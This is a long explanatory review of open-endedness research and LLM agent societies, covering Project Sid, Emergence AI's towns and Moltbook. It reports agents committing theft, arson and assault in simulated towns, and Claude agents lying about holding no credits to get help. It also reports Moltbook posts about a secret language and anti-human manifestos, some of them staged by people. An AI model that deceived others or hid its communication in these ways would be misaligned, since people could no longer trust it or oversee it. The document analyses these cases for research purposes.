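Novelty means that errors rise from left to right, and learnability means that they fall from top to bottom. A television showing random noise isn't novel, because once the observer has worked out that every pixel is random, each new picture is exactly as unpredictable as the last. If somebody keeps switching the television to unrelated random channels, it may keep surprising the observer, but it isn't learnable, because past channels don't help to predict the next.

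Whether a system is open-ended depends on who observes it and for how long. A series of aircraft designs may be open-ended to an engineering student, incomprehensible to a mouse and familiar to an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace. Hughes and colleagues illustrate the effect of time with AdA, an agent that learned to solve an ever wider range of tasks in a simulated 3D world. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training, so they call it open-ended with a time horizon of about one month.

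By this definition, a language model trained on a fixed body of text isn't open-ended to anyone who can model that text. It may seem open-ended to a person, because nobody can remember everything it was trained on. Hughes and colleagues say a model could still be open-ended if developers retrain it on new data, or if it combines ideas in its prompt and some outside check shows which combinations work.

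*An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) builds on this work but applies the term to the environment in which a system learns. It defines an environment as open-ended if continual improvement requires new information at a rate that doesn't fall to zero. This would exclude a game that a player can eventually master completely.

### A Go program that passes one test and fails the other

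Hughes and colleagues treat the successive training versions of AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the best human players, as the program's artifacts. Later versions play moves that surprise experts, and experts who study those moves improve their own play. AlphaGo is therefore open-ended to those experts, but it would not be open-ended to an observer who already knew perfect play.

If we apply Bedau and colleagues' statistics and count each version as a component, the diversity is always 1, because each new version replaces the one before. A system whose diversity never grows can't be in class 3. Counting tactics instead of versions might give a different answer, at least for a while.

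The opposite disagreement is also possible. In a simulated world, islands could appear at an ever faster rate and sink after a fixed time. On each island, only creatures whose genes contain that island's random ten-digit code can eat. The number of well-adapted genotypes could grow without limit, which would put the world in class 3, but an observer who understood the codes would have nothing more to learn.

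AlphaGo also shows that optimising a fixed objective can be open-ended in Hughes and colleagues' sense, since its only objective was to win. The activity statistics are better for testing whether selection made an innovation last. The observer's test seems closer to what people mean by the broader claim that a system never stops inventing, although it requires agreement on an observer.

### Tierra and Avida

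In the early 1990s the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a world of small programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for memory and processor time. Ray wrote the first program by hand but gave the programs no goal. Some programs soon evolved into parasites that used other programs' code to copy themselves, and others evolved to exploit the parasites. Avida, a similar system from 1993, gives programs extra processor time for solving set arithmetic problems.

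Standish's *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* describes how both systems produced a rich variety of programs at first, but the novelty then petered out. The usual explanation is that they exhausted the possibilities of a simple environment. Standish measured the complexity of Tierra's programs by estimating how many of their instructions affected their behaviour. Over a run of six billion instructions, the longest programs grew from about 80 instructions to 526, but complexity did not increase. An early 80-instruction program scored 70, whereas a much later 397-instruction program scored 34. Most of the added instructions had no effect on behaviour. Standish cautions that the run wasn't especially long and that real complexity might take longer to build up.

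In Avida, complexity rose when researchers rewarded a sequence of arithmetic tasks. This is weaker evidence of open-endedness because people had written the list of tasks.

*A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (Bedau, Snyder and colleagues, 1997) found no lasting rise in activity in two other systems, one of them much like Tierra. The other, called Bugs, has a clear limit. Its creatures live on blocks of nine squares of food, and the best strategies visit the squares in a repeating cycle. Longer cycles support more creatures, but no cycle can be longer than nine squares.

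Limits can also come from the rules for interaction. *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2015) notes that programs in Tierra and Avida can't normally write to one another's memory, which keeps them from being destroyed too easily but also leaves them fairly isolated. A larger world may allow more complex creatures to evolve. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* reports that in a system called Geb, the complexity of the most complex creature kept rising as researchers enlarged both the world and the creatures' maximum brain size. The increase was only logarithmic, so each doubling added about the same amount of complexity.

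### Self-replicating programs from random code

Tierra and Avida start with a program that can already copy itself. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tested whether such programs could arise from random bytes. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, such as to move a pointer or copy a byte.

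In each round, the computer paired the programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result as one program and then separated the halves. A program could overwrite itself or its partner. There was no score, and nobody chose which programs to keep.

In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-replicating programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. They rarely seemed to be there from the start. Only 3 of 1,000 runs had a takeover within the first 128 rounds, compared with 22% of runs in which the researchers planted a working replicator. Takeovers were also common without random mutation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another.

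A follow-up by an overlapping team revised that conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that runs a program next to random bytes for five generations and checks whether most of the program survives. This let them find the first replicator even if it died out immediately. On average, the soup produced about 5 million programs before a replicator appeared, while drawing entirely random programs took 29 million. Random drawing took only 450,000 programs when about half the bytes were instructions, and one further adjustment cut this to 94,000.

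Interaction is therefore not an especially good way to find replicators, although the random methods benefited from people's knowledge of the language. But interaction lets replicators spread once they appear. When Knierim and colleagues allowed programs to combine copied fragments only in very simple ways, replicators still appeared but did not take over.

The replicators spread by natural selection, without an explicit score to rank them. The evidence that they keep producing novelty is weaker. In a version using the instruction set of the Z80, a real processor, a first wave of replicators formed a small ecosystem, and a second wave with a better copying method usually replaced it. In another version, several kinds of replicator still coexisted after 20,000 steps. With a different processor, the 8080, the winners always seemed to be the same two bytes repeated.

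Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call their evidence of later complexity anecdotal and leave open how much complexity can arise. Two or three waves of improvement could come from a process that continues or from one that stops at the best available copying method. The programs can't change the interpreter that runs them, which *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points to as one possible limit.

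### Neural networks that evolve by survival alone

In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) simulated creatures controlled by neural networks in grid worlds of up to about a million squares. The largest populations exceeded 60,000. Each creature has a small network that turns what it senses into one of a few actions, such as moving, eating, attacking or reproducing. Creatures need water, energy and "biomass", the material from which they make offspring. A child gets a copy of its parent's network weights with random noise added. The weights then stay fixed, so the networks don't learn during the creatures' lives.

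On a map with sea on one side and a beach on the other, early creatures wandered onto land, couldn't find their way back and died of thirst. Their bodies left biomass on the beach, and the sea ran short of it. In one run without a compass, the population died out after about 185,000 steps. In a similar run with a compass, at around 150,000 steps, some creatures began to walk inland, eat and return to the water, which Bejjani and colleagues call "mining". By 200,000 steps, they had cleared the biomass from the beach.

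Creatures with a compass evolved mining in all 12 runs on the three largest maps and in five of the eight runs on the two smallest. Creatures without one did so in one of 20 runs. In other experiments, creatures that could see nearby squares moved less, ate more and rarely attacked, but about three quarters of their attacks killed something.

These are new behaviours that nobody rewarded, and the creatures had changed the environment that selected them. But after the miners cleared the beach, the population in that run stayed largely stable for the remaining 1.8 million steps. Behaviour could still have changed while the population was stable, so this doesn't show whether new behaviours kept appearing. The networks also have a fixed size and no memory, which limits what they could ever do. In *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026), the study's leader, Aaron Walsman,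 says "We don't know yet" what it would take for a virtual octopus to evolve.

### New mathematics as a hard case

In 2026, AI systems produced a series of mathematical results that were new to experts. These results are far more impressive than anything in the soup or the grid worlds. But people or companies usually chose the problems, and programs called proof checkers could test whether an attempt had succeeded by verifying each step of the argument.

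The case for calling this open-ended begins with Hughes and colleagues' everyday example of a research laboratory whose papers keep surprising a student elsewhere, while each paper helps her understand later ones. A series of AI proofs can do the same for a mathematician. The fixed test of success doesn't matter much, because the rules of Go are also fixed and AlphaGo still qualifies. A proof checker is also less restrictive than the benchmarks used to select agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine, because a benchmark score can't go above 100%, but there are always more theorems to prove. The checker determines whether a proof is valid, not which statements are worth proving or which ideas to use.

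A sceptic can reply that it is easy to produce theorems endlessly, since a computer could prove 1 + 1 = 2, then 2 + 1 = 3, and so on forever. Inventive mathematics depends on finding fruitful questions, and if people find them, the open-ended system is the mathematical community together with its tools. Hughes and colleagues themselves warn that an open-ended system working in all of mathematics might end up proving obscure theorems unless someone could direct it.

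The run has also been short, and it drew on problems that people had been collecting for decades. Suppose mathematicians have 1,000 good unsolved problems and pose 50 more each year, and AI can solve 400 a year. The stock shrinks by 350 a year and runs out in just under three years. After that, AI can solve only 50 a year. The early years would look like unlimited progress. Progress wouldn't slow if the solutions suggested enough good new problems, so whether they do is one of the most useful things to measure.

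The system would also stop being open-ended to human observers if its proofs became so long or strange that mathematicians learned nothing from them, even though the proofs would still pass the checker.

*Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2018) distinguishes three kinds of novelty. Exploratory novelty fits within an existing description of a system, expansive novelty requires a new description built from existing concepts, and transformational novelty requires a new concept. A proof that combines known techniques would be exploratory, while one that introduced a new kind of mathematical object, which others then needed to describe their own work, might be transformational.

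On balance, the results of 2026 are good evidence that people and AI together form an open-ended system, at least over a short horizon, but they don't show that AI would be open-ended alone. To test that, researchers could let a system choose its own problems for several years, with no new human mathematics to read, and regularly ask experts whether its work still surprised them and whether they were still learning from it. They could also apply the activity statistics to the system's lemmas by counting how often later proofs used each one. They would then compare these counts with a shadow record in which proofs picked valid lemmas at random.

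### Three common errors

Counting rare outputs as novelty is a mistake, because almost any long random output is unique. A sequence of 100 coin tosses has almost certainly never occurred before, but nobody learns anything from it. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* describes a simple system by Hintze that keeps generating new entities that are statistically much the same. Automatic scores can have the same flaw. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses an "open-endedness score" that compares each frame of a simulation with earlier frames, so it measures only visual novelty.

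The AI version of Picbreeder, the picture-breeding website, shows why results need to be compared with random choice. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* measured how widely the published pictures were spread across a space of visual features. The standard agents scored 0.614, and choosing at random scored 0.612. The agents' judgement added almost nothing on that measure, though they did somewhat better than random choice at producing recognisable objects.

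Another error is to stop a run before it levels off. Suppose a process can produce only 1,000 kinds of thing and makes one at random at each step. After 100 steps it will have produced about 95 kinds, and after 200 steps about 181, which looks like steady invention. But it will have produced only about 632 after 1,000 steps and 993 after 5,000. Someone who watched only the first 200 steps couldn't tell this process from one with no limit. A flat stretch can also mislead, because novelty may resume later. The only creatures that evolved mining without a compass started after 275,000 steps. A finite run can show only that novelty continued for a stated time, preferably much longer than similar systems took to level off.

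The third error is particular to language models, which are trained on a vast amount of human writing. If a population of agents comes up with a festival, a currency or a legal code, the idea may have been in the model from the start. This is a concern for simulated towns such as Project Sid, because their agents run on models trained on text about real towns. A fair control would prompt a single copy of the same model for ideas, on its own and with the same number of tokens. Only ideas that the population produces and the single copy doesn't can be evidence that the population adds something, and even those may be rearrangements of things people wrote. The soup of random bytes and the grid worlds avoid the problem, because their programs and networks began with no human text.

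## Simulated towns and the tests for a society or civilisation

An agent in a simulated town can vote, preach or levy taxes, and the model behind it was trained on text about people doing these things. The builders of such towns often describe them as steps towards an AI civilisation. Whether that description is right depends on what a group has to do to count as a civilisation.

### From a crowd to a civilisation

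In 1950, the archaeologist V. Gordon Childe listed ten features that set the first cities apart from villages, including full-time specialists, taxes, monumental buildings and writing. No single feature is decisive. The Inca, for example, ran an empire without writing in the usual sense. Researchers in cultural evolution focus more on how a group comes to know more than any member could have worked out alone. Together, the two fields suggest five criteria to test on agents.

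The most familiar test is division of labour, in which members do different work and rely on what the others produce. Thirty agents with thirty different job titles don't divide labour if each still gathers its own food.

A society also has norms that its members enforce, for example by punishing or avoiding people who break them. Shared behaviour isn't enough, because agents that run on the same model will act alike in many ways even if they never meet.

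The institutions of a society or civilisation outlast the people who set them up, as a court carries on after its first judges retire. One could test a simulated town for this by replacing its agents one at a time until no founder remains, then checking whether its institutions continue.

A civilisation's knowledge accumulates, so people can eventually do things that no one person could invent in a lifetime, such as building an ocean-going ship. Researchers call this cumulative culture. As with novelty, the test for a group of agents is whether it achieves more than a single agent with the same total computing time.

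Finally, a society has some control over the resources it depends on. Agents need computing power and electricity, but usually somebody else pays for both and can switch them off.

| Group | How members work | What holds it together | When members leave | Who supplies its resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | Separately | Being in the same place | It shrinks or breaks up | Outsiders, or each member separately |
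| Team | On parts of one task | The task, or a manager | It may replace them, but it usually ends with the task | Whoever set the task |
| Society | Depending on one another | Norms that members enforce | Newcomers learn their roles and knowledge | Mostly its members |
| Civilisation | As full-time specialists, often serving strangers | Formal institutions such as courts | Institutions and records last for generations | Its members, with a surplus to feed the specialists |

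A band of hunter-gatherers meets all five criteria, so a civilisation differs from other human societies mainly in scale and organisation. A busy website for agents, such as Moltbook, may still be a crowd rather than a society.

### Project Sid

In *Project Sid*, Ahn, Becker and colleagues (2024) put groups of agents into Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build things. They define a civilisation as an advanced society with specialised roles, organised government and progress in areas such as science, art and commerce. This definition doesn't require institutions to outlast their members or the group to control its resources, and these are probably the hardest criteria for a simulation to meet.

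Agents in such worlds can easily say things that don't match their situation or actions. An agent with no food might say it is eating a bagel, then later read that statement and conclude that it needn't look for food. It might also promise someone a pickaxe while another part of its program sends it exploring. The project's agent architecture, PIANO, is designed to prevent this. Its ten modules run at the same time, handling jobs such as memory, speech and setting goals, and share one record of the agent's state. A "cognitive controller" receives a filtered selection from that record, makes the main decisions and sends them to the other modules so that the agent's words match its actions.

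Ahn and colleagues first tested agents that started too far apart to meet. These agents collected an average of 17 different kinds of item in half an hour. In a four-hour run, 49 agents together collected about 320 kinds, roughly a third of those in the game, and then levelled off. These results could be a useful baseline for testing whether groups that can teach one another collect clearly more kinds, which would suggest cumulative culture, but the main experiments on groups measured other things.

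In the experiment on specialisation, 30 agents with identical personalities lived in a village for 20 minutes. The designers gave them a shared goal, to survive and create an efficient village, and told them where to find farmland, minerals, animals and a forest, but did not assign jobs. Every few seconds, each agent set itself a goal that took account of what the others seemed to be doing. Another language model later used these goals to label each agent a farmer, a guard, an engineer and so on.

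Most agents kept their roles and did work that matched them, with farmers gathering seeds and guards making fences. When the designers removed the module that tracks other agents' intentions, roles became more alike and kept changing. This is good evidence that agents chose their roles partly in response to one another, because the village and the goal stayed the same. The experiment measured what agents in each role did, but it didn't test whether they depended on one another's work, such as whether the farmers fed the guards, or whether 30 generalists would have managed just as well.

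The experiment on taxes started with a constitution, written by the designers, that required agents to put 20% of their belongings into community chests whenever a signal marked a tax season. Twenty-five citizens lived under it, together with three "influencers" who argued either for or against taxation. An election manager, also an agent, turned the citizens' comments into amendments. The citizens voted on these, and everyone received the amended constitution halfway through the run.

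Before the vote, citizens paid about 20% in tax. In one run with anti-tax influencers, the vote cut the rate to between 5% and 10%, and payments fell to 9%. With pro-tax influencers, payments rose. When the designers kept the old constitution regardless of the vote, payments didn't change, so the agents seem to have been responding to the law and not directly to the influencers. When the agents lacked some modules, payments rose after the vote whichever side the influencers took. The missing modules evidently mattered, but the rise remains unexplained.

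Obedience is weak evidence of a norm here, because language models generally follow instructions in their prompts. The designers left out police to keep the simulation simple. In several runs, a guard chose to watch over the chests, the closest the experiment came to enforcement. A useful control would give agents the same text but describe it as the law of a neighbouring town. If they still paid, they would be following any instruction that looked like a law.

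The experiment on religion was a single run with 500 agents, spread over six towns and the countryside. Runs with more than 1,000 agents overloaded the game's server. The designers put 20 priests in one town and gave them a strong desire to convert others to Pastafarianism, a parody religion that worships a flying spaghetti monster. They counted an agent as a "direct convert" if it said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an "indirect" one if it said just "pasta" or "spaghetti". The number of converts was still rising after two hours.

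That number could never have fallen, because agents could move up this scale but not down it. An agent who told a priest "I will never be a Pastafarian" would have been counted permanently as a convert. The experiment does show cultural transmission, since words passed from agent to agent and reached other towns, but not that any agent believed anything or lived differently as a result. There was also no comparison run without priests, so we can't tell how often agents would have mentioned spaghetti anyway.

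Towns in the same run also developed different interests. Agents in one town often discussed the environment, while those in another liked pranks. The designers hadn't planted these topics, but they had given every agent a randomly generated personality. Each town started with 33 agents, so a few with a taste for pranks might explain the difference.

Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that agents built on models trained on human writing can't show how democracy or money would emerge from nothing.

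### Emergence AI's five towns

Project Sid's villages lasted minutes or hours. Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* describes five towns that the company ran for 15 days each. *Emergence World* (2026), a longer paper by the company's researchers Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, gives more of the data.

Each town had ten agents with the same ten roles, such as explorer, conflict mediator and resource strategist. In each of four towns, all the agents ran on a single model. The fifth had three Gemini agents, three Grok, two Claude and two GPT. The company used cheaper models rather than each developer's best. Agents could visit more than 40 places and use over 120 tools, some of which worked only in certain places. They also received real news and weather.

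An agent's energy fell constantly, and the agent died if its energy reached zero. Recharging cost credits. Agents started with three credits and could earn more by presenting their achievements to the others, who voted on which agents deserved a grant. Any agent could propose a law, which needed 70% approval to pass. The table combines results from both reports and counts successful punches, thefts and arson as crimes.

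| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Voting | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 and still rising | Moderate, with some dissent | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | The most votes, closely divided | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about four days | 183 | Little | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within seven days | 2 | None | 0 |

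Emergence AI ran each set-up "several" times but published only one representative run of each. It reports that the numbers varied between runs but the general outcome stayed the same. Without the other runs, readers can't tell how reliably a Claude town stays peaceful or a Grok town dies out. The company also concludes that agent societies collapse suddenly rather than gradually, and that creativity may reduce stability. One published run per town is far too little to support either claim, and the second depends largely on the Gemini town.

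The press quickly repeated the most striking numbers. Fortune (2026) contrasted the crime-free Claude town with the Grok town's 183 crimes and extinction. Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026) opens by saying that the result was chaos each time, which isn't true of the Claude town. According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the project's researchers think the models turned to crime because they had ample time to evolve distinct personalities. But in the Grok town's logs, agents punched each other within hours of the start, and five of the ten had broken the rules by the end of the first day.

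Some published figures also need care. The first report gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, but the breakdown by agent from Akkil and colleagues adds up to 237. Akkil and colleagues suggest that crime there levelled off because the behaviour had run its course or because residents had begun to restrain one another. The first report offers a simpler explanation, that seven of the ten agents had died.

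The 98% approval rate in the Claude town may overstate how much its agents agreed. The proposer counted as voting in favour, so a law passed automatically once six others had backed it. Agents cast an average of 5.7 votes per proposal, which suggests that voting often stopped once a law had passed, before the other three residents had voted.

### What the prompts supplied

All the agents read that they lived in "an agent civilization". The resource strategist read in its role description that the economy should "punish inaction and reward impact", and on the first day in the Claude town it proposed a tax on inactive residents. The community anchor was supposed to preserve history and create rituals. In the mixed town, it built a monument to dead agents.

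The prompts also presented crime as an option. They listed punching among the ways to restore "influence", one of the needs agents had to keep up, but also described violence as criminal. The description of the arson tool told agents to use it only if their character was "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which seems to invite agents to play such a character.

All five towns had the same instructions, so the instructions alone can't explain why one was peaceful and another violent. But they make the towns poor evidence that agents would invent taxes or memorials unprompted.

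### Was there a society?

The agents had different jobs and formed relationships, but the evidence on whether they enforced norms is harder to interpret. The Claude town had no crime to punish. This was probably due more to the model than to the town, because the two Claude agents in the mixed town also behaved well, committing three offences in 8,168 actions while living among arsonists.

Emergence AI interprets those three offences as a sign that safe agents can learn bad norms from their neighbours. One agent, Kade, committed all three, threatening and twice robbing another resident, Flora, who had twice burned down Kade's home. Nobody burned Kade's home in the Claude town, and Kade might have retaliated there too if someone had. The Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town but only 0.4% in the mixed one. Their neighbours may have restrained them, but we would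 need many mixed towns, with each model taking every role in turn, to be sure.

A better candidate for enforcement is a vote to remove an agent called Mira, apparently in the mixed town, where Mira had committed over 100 crimes. Emergence AI presents this as an agent choosing its own end, since Mira cast the deciding vote. It could also be norm enforcement, if the others voted to remove Mira because of its crimes.

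Agents can be dishonest even in a town without crime. Akkil and colleagues compared agents' messages with the record of who held credits. In the Claude town, they confirmed 18 messages in which an agent asked for help and claimed to have no credits while still holding some, more than in any other town. These messages came from only a few separate episodes, since the same lie sent to five agents counted five times.

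The towns couldn't show whether institutions outlast their members, because no new members arrived. In the mixed town, the survivors approved a proposal to admit a newcomer called Lux and wrote a welcome letter. The program that ran the town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared.

The best sign of accumulating knowledge comes from the same town. On day 12, a Claude agent published a statistical analysis of 2,110 actions, cited four earlier papers by residents and assigned probabilities to four predictions. However, a single agent might have done as much alone. Agents could also have built up a shared stock of tools by writing new ones, but only two new tools entered use across all five towns, and agents used them nine times in total.

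The group had no real control over its resources either. Agents could trade and steal credits, but Emergence AI ran the computers and set the rules for earning credits and losing energy.

These deaths were not natural selection, because no agent left any copies. If the most violent agents die first, a town becomes more peaceful, but this is only part of natural selection, as in Godfrey-Smith's example of the disease. Emergence AI could add reproduction by replacing each dead agent with a copy of a survivor, including its memories and the core beliefs it wrote for itself. It would then need a neutral control that copied survivors at random.

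### Agreeing on a name

It is hard to tell what caused any behaviour in a town, because roles, laws and live news all affect the agents at once. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) reports a much simpler experiment, which tests whether a group can settle on a convention. A convention is a shared way of doing something when another way would work equally well, such as driving on the left.

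The standard version had 24 agents and ten possible names, each a single letter. The program repeatedly picked two agents at random, and each chose a name. If the names matched, both gained 100 points, and otherwise both lost 50. Each agent had a record of its last five meetings but no information that it belonged to a larger group. There was no reward for agreement across the whole group.

The groups still reached agreement. With three of the four models tested, all the agents were using the same name by about the fifteenth round. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed. Flint Ashery and colleagues repeated the standard experiment 40 times for some models and at least 20 times for the others, so we know much more about the reliability of this result than about that of the town results.

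Some names won more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. The clearest example used Llama 3.1 and two names, Q and M. Agents chose M 50.8% of the time at their first meeting, which is consistent with chance. They nearly always repeated a name after a successful match and switched after a failure. By the third meeting, they chose M 56.3% of the time.

The preference came from how agents responded to mixed experiences. An agent that played M against Q, then Q against M, chose M next 84.8% of the time. With the two names swapped, it chose Q next only 45.1% of the time. As more agents use M, others meet it more often, so the imbalance grows. Testing the agents only before their first meeting would not have revealed this preference.

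Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents who always used the losing name. In one Llama 3 group, one of these agents out of 48 was enough to overturn the weaker of the two conventions. In one Llama 2 group, it took 16 out of 24, a majority. Similar experiments with people found a threshold of around 25%.

This is good evidence for shared conventions but not for an enforced norm, because the program imposes the penalty and takes points from both agents equally. The experimenters could test enforcement by letting agents spend their own points to fine those who use the wrong name.

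### Are agents replaying human societies?

The strongest objection to all these experiments is that the models' training data includes text about towns, taxes and coordination games. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, apply this objection to the naming experiment. They described the game to 14 models and asked whether it resembled anything familiar. Most identified it as a coordination game and gave the strategy of repeating a choice that has worked. Fewer, though still many, correctly predicted how the game would end. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that the agents may be reproducing what their training data contains about such games.

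They also object that a rule built into the simulation keeps agents using a name that has succeeded, which makes agreement unsurprising. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answer that the rule explains agreement within a pair, but not within a whole group. If one pair settles on Q and another on M, and everyone always sticks with what worked, the group will never agree.

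The researchers also asked models whether the game involved one partner or a whole population. Every model said one partner, so the agents don't appear to have been following a remembered script about populations. No script could have specified which letter to choose. In some Llama 3.1 groups, everyone agreed on the weaker name and then switched to the other one without any stubborn agents pushing them to, which would be odd if they were just carrying out a textbook solution.

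The reply is convincing for the naming game, partly because the answer was arbitrary. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that other games are more vulnerable. They informally tested models with the ultimatum game, a well-known experiment in which one player offers another a share of some money, and most models attributed their choices to the published research.

The objection is much stronger for the towns, because taxes and religions are more like the ultimatum game than like a choice between Q and M. It defeats the claim that the agents invented these things, but it doesn't settle whether they have working norms, since people also get most of their norms from elsewhere. A country that copies its legal code from a neighbour still has laws if its people enforce them. Barrie and Törnberg themselves point out a human version of the same problem: economics students are more likely than others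 to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games.

A behaviour is a norm if members of a group follow it partly because others expect them to, and would stop or switch to something else if those expectations changed. If agents are only acting out a familiar story, the other agents hardly affect what they do. Several experiments could distinguish following a norm from acting out a story.

| Control | Expected result if agents are replaying text | Expected result if a norm is at work |
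|---|---|---|
| Give some agents the memories of agents from another run | They behave much as before | They follow the other group's norm until their new neighbours' reactions change their behaviour |
| Plant an arbitrary rule unlike any in human writing | Agents drift back to something familiar | They keep the rule and pass it on |
| Replace the founders one at a time | Newcomers conform from the moment they arrive | Newcomers have to learn, and the norm survives the last founder |
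| Hide who broke a rule, so that nobody can respond | Compliance stays the same | Compliance falls, at least eventually |

The results may well be mixed. An agent might start out inclined to pay taxes and also pay more reliably because others are watching. Measuring the size of each effect would then be more informative than choosing one explanation.

A check that takes less compute is to give one copy of the model a town's starting prompts and have it predict what will happen. If it can predict the outcome in detail, the agents' interactions probably added little. Its prediction should be poor if the outcome depends on which agents happen to meet, as in the naming game.

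None of this would show whether agents could invent an institution. Barrie and Törnberg would want strict control over the training data to test that. Developers could hardly remove every mention of money from the text used to train a leading model, but they could train a small model on text that never mentions taking turns, then see whether a group of its agents worked out how to share a single tool.

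## Agent social networks and text that spreads between agents

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Thousands of people enrolled their own agents, which posted, commented and voted in public. Unlike a simulated town, it had no designer who picked the participants and could run it again. Its records are far larger than those of any simulated town, but they don't show who was behind a post.

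### How Moltbook worked

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht built Moltbook with his agent, Clawd Clawderberg. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, he wanted something like Reddit where only agents could post directly. Five days after he began work, the site claimed to have 1.5 million agents.

The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that works with any language model. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) explains that OpenClaw keeps an agent's character in one text file and a summary of its history in another. The agent reads both files each time it starts running, and can edit them. To connect an agent to Moltbook, its owner installed a file with instructions to fetch a checklist from Moltbook's server and carry it out, every four hours at first and every 30 minutes from 5 February (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026, *Form Without Function*). An agent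 could therefore post for weeks without its owner doing anything, but the owner could also tell it what to post at any time.

Within days, agents on Moltbook seemed to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism, writing manifestos against humanity and planning a secret language. Clark called the site an "agent ecology" in *Into the mist*. Earlier demonstrations had involved tens or hundreds of agents, and Clark asked whether tens of thousands might use Moltbook as a shared scratchpad to influence newcomers and coordinate on a large scale.

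The security company Wiz then found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled Moltbook's 1.5 million agents. It also found that Moltbook had left its database open, which let anyone post as any agent. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that people had staged the most famous post about a secret language this way.

Meta announced on 10 March that it was buying Moltbook (Fortune, *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook*, 2026), and Moltbook's founders joined Meta's Superintelligence Labs, according to DW. An executive's internal post, quoted in TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*, suggests that Meta wanted the registry that ties each agent to a human owner. Moltbook claimed 2.8 million agents at the time, but owners had verified just under 200,000 of them, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta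 just snapped up Moltbook, the ‘Reddit for AI’*.

The site is still running but is much quieter. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 184,909 active agents up to 6 October. The number of agents active each week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and has since fallen by more than 90%. By October, agents wrote about 10,000 posts a day, and only a few tens of new agents joined in each day.

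### Which posts did people prompt?

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate scheduled posts from posts prompted by people. An agent that follows its schedule should post at fairly even intervals, whereas people prompt agents at irregular times. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by their mean. Gaps of 4, 4, 3 and 5 hours give 0.18. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same mean but give 1.30. Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by people.

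The data covered 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents over fourteen days, but only 9,838 agents had the five posts needed to be measured. Of these, 15.3% were classified as autonomous and 54.8% as influenced by people, with the rest in between. Li also looked for the first agent to post on each of six viral topics, and none of these agents was clearly autonomous.

However, a scheduled agent doesn't post every time it wakes, which is a serious problem for the method. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability *p* each time, with no human involvement. The coefficient of variation of its gaps is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts half the time scores 0.71, and one that posts a tenth of the time scores 0.95. Only agents that post more than three quarters of the time score below 0.5. An outage, or a change of schedule like the one on 5 February, could push a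 fully automatic agent above 1.

Zerhoudi and colleagues' data also show that irregular timing is a poor sign that a person is typing. Among the 100 busiest agents still active near the end of their study, 99 had irregular timing, yet nobody could have been typing their posts. The busiest agent performed 58,995 actions, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between them. These figures include comments, which Li left out, so the two measures aren't quite the same.

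Li mainly checked the method using an outage. The site went down on 31 January because of the security hole and returned on 3 February with every agent's login reset. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and Li concludes that people brought their agents back first. But elsewhere Li attributes a high share of agents with regular timing between 3 and 6 February to scheduled agents resuming before people did, which conflicts with that conclusion. The reset also affected every agent, so owners had to reconnect the scheduled ones too.

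Lewis uses 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments from the first twelve days to argue that agents acted autonomously. In Lewis's view, the timestamps of three agents rule out a person operating them by hand. These agents also wrote about their own memory files and limits. Lewis also found agents borrowing from Islamic scholarship, which traces a saying of the Prophet through a chain of named transmitters. The agents proposed similar chains for checking whether a memory or a piece of software was genuine. Three agents are too few to show how common such behaviour was, and their owners may have written the character files that led to it.

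An owner can dictate a post word for word, ask for one on a given subject, or write a character file and then leave the agent alone. The timing of posts could at best reveal the first two. Moltbook also influenced what agents wrote. Posts about "my human" made up 17.2% of the total before the outage, but Li traced the phrase to the site's instructions, which suggested the subject. To test any method of attribution, researchers could recruit owners to log every instruction they give, then compare the method's results with the logs.

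### Conversation without much exchange

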